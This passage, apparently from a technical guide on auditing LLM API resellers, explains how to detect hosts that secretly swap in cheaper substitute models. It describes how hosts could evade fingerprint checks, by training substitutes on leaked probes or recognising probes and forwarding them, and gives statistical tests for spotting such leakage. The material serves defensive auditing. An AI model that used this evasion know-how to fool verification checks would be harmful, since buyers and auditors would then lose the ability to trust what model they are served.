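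Liu's results show why a substitute model's score should be considered together with the change in its perplexity. One substitute trained to imitate Gemma-2-2B scored 97 times the threshold, and its perplexity rose 436-fold, which would make it useless to customers. A substitute for Qwen3-1.7B scored only 2.8 times the threshold, and its perplexity rose by 55%. The test rejected both because their scores were above the threshold, but the Qwen substitute is much closer to something a seller could use.

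Cheating is worthwhile for a host only if running the substitute saves more than preparing it costs. Suppose the target costs $10 per million tokens to run and the substitute costs $2, a saving of $8. If the substitute costs $4,000 to prepare, the host recovers the money after 500 million tokens. If an auditor changes the kind of question before then and the host has to train again, the host could lose money on the preparation.

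Even a careful tester may fail to find the best way to train a substitute. Testers can check for this by giving the host more information, which should never make it less successful because it can ignore what it doesn't need. In Liu's Qwen experiments, the best substitute trained with full access to the scoring calculation scored 4.99, further from the 1.51 threshold than the 4.19 reached without that access. The training with full access was therefore probably not the best possible, and a more skilled host might get closer to the threshold than either substitute did.

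### Detecting a leak by comparing old and fresh probes

An evaluation before use can't detect whether a particular host has since learned the probes. To check, the auditor can send the host some old probes and some fresh ones of equal difficulty. The target model should match equally often on both sets, and an unprepared substitute should too, but at a lower rate. A host that has prepared for the old probes will match more often on those.

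Suppose an endpoint matches 19 of 20 old probes but only 8 of 20 fresh ones. If $p_o$ and $p_f$ are the two match rates and $p$ is the rate for all 40 probes together, the standard comparison of two proportions is

$$z = \frac{p_o - p_f}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{20}\right)}} = \frac{0.95-0.40}{\sqrt{0.675 \times 0.325 \times 0.1}} \approx 3.7.$$

An exact calculation is safer with so few probes. If 27 matches fell at random among the 40 probes, at least 19 would fall on the old ones only about once in 4,600 times. The endpoint is therefore suspect, even though it matched on nearly all the old probes.

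The comparison depends on the two groups being equally difficult. The best way to ensure this is to write all the probes together and split them at random, sending one half now and keeping the other for later. The auditor should also collect the target's answers to both halves again, at the same time, in case the official model has changed. If the model is closed, collecting them reveals the reserved half to its developer.

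An auditor who tests many sellers needs a strict threshold. With 50 honest sellers and a threshold of $z = 3$, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 6.5%. With the common threshold of 1.64, the auditor would expect two or three false alarms.

A large gap could mean either that the host trained a substitute on the old probes or that it recognises them and forwards them to the target. The difference matters little to the buyer, whose ordinary requests probably go to a different model in either case. It matters more to the auditor, because probes that look like ordinary use are harder to recognise but may not help against training.

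Finding no gap is weaker evidence than finding one. If training carries over fully to fresh probes, the substitute will match about 19 of 20 in both groups, and so will a host that recognises every probe of that kind. Partial carry-over is also hard to detect with few probes. If 19 of 20 old probes match and 14 of 20 fresh ones do, $z$ is only 2.1, whereas 100 probes in each group with the same match rates would give about 4.7.

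For a developer looking for copies, the gap is reversed. A copy trained to evade detection will fail to match the leaked fingerprints but still match the fresh ones, while an unrelated model will match almost none of either. Matching only the fresh fingerprints is therefore evidence that the model is a copy and that someone tried to conceal it.

### When should an auditor retire a probe?

Once a probe appears in a publication or a proof of ownership, the auditor should assume that every host knows it. After a private test, the auditor should assume that the tested host knows the probe, along with any other host that may share its logs or supplier. A match on a retired probe should no longer count in the target's favour, but a failure can still expose a careless seller, and comparing results on retired and fresh probes is still useful.

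An auditor who draws probes from a private pool can decide in advance how much leakage to tolerate. In the earlier example, each test draws 10 probes from 1,000 and passes a host that matches on at least 7. To keep the false acceptance rate at or below 5%, the auditor should replace the used probes after about 15 tests, when the host has seen about 14% of the pool.

If trained substitutes pass on fresh probes during the evaluation, the auditor has to retire that whole kind of question. A large gap between results on old and fresh probes in a real audit is less serious, because the auditor only has to retire the old set. The gap is evidence that fresh probes of that kind still work against that host.

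### How should an auditor state a verdict?

An auditor should report each verdict with the rate of false alarms, the chance of missing a dishonest host, and what the auditor assumed the host knew. The report should also state what share of requests the host would have to divert before the test could detect it. Zhang, Zhang and Qin specify both error rates and treat diverting every request separately from diverting only some.

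The auditor also has to define what counts as substitution. Zhang, Zhang and Qin exclude changes in temperature or reasoning effort, because a reseller who bills by the token doesn't profit from them. A buyer may still want to count these changes if they make the answers worse. The system-prompt experiments by Wang and colleagues showed that the list of permitted settings matters to honest sellers too.

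The average false alarm rate can be low even when one honest seller's endpoint is falsely flagged nearly every time. *API-TAIL* therefore requires a false alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest endpoint it evaluates. It also redraws the calibration samples 20 times and requires the result to hold in at least 16 of those draws, to guard against a threshold that happened to suit one sample.

A proper statement of the ten-probe result would be: "The endpoint passed. The target model passes 99.9% of the time. A substitute passes 1% of the time if the host knew none of the probes, and 64% if it had trained on six of them." Suppose a buyer thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of a substitute. The pass lowers that chance to about 0.3% if the host knew none of the probes, but only to about 14% if it had trained on six.
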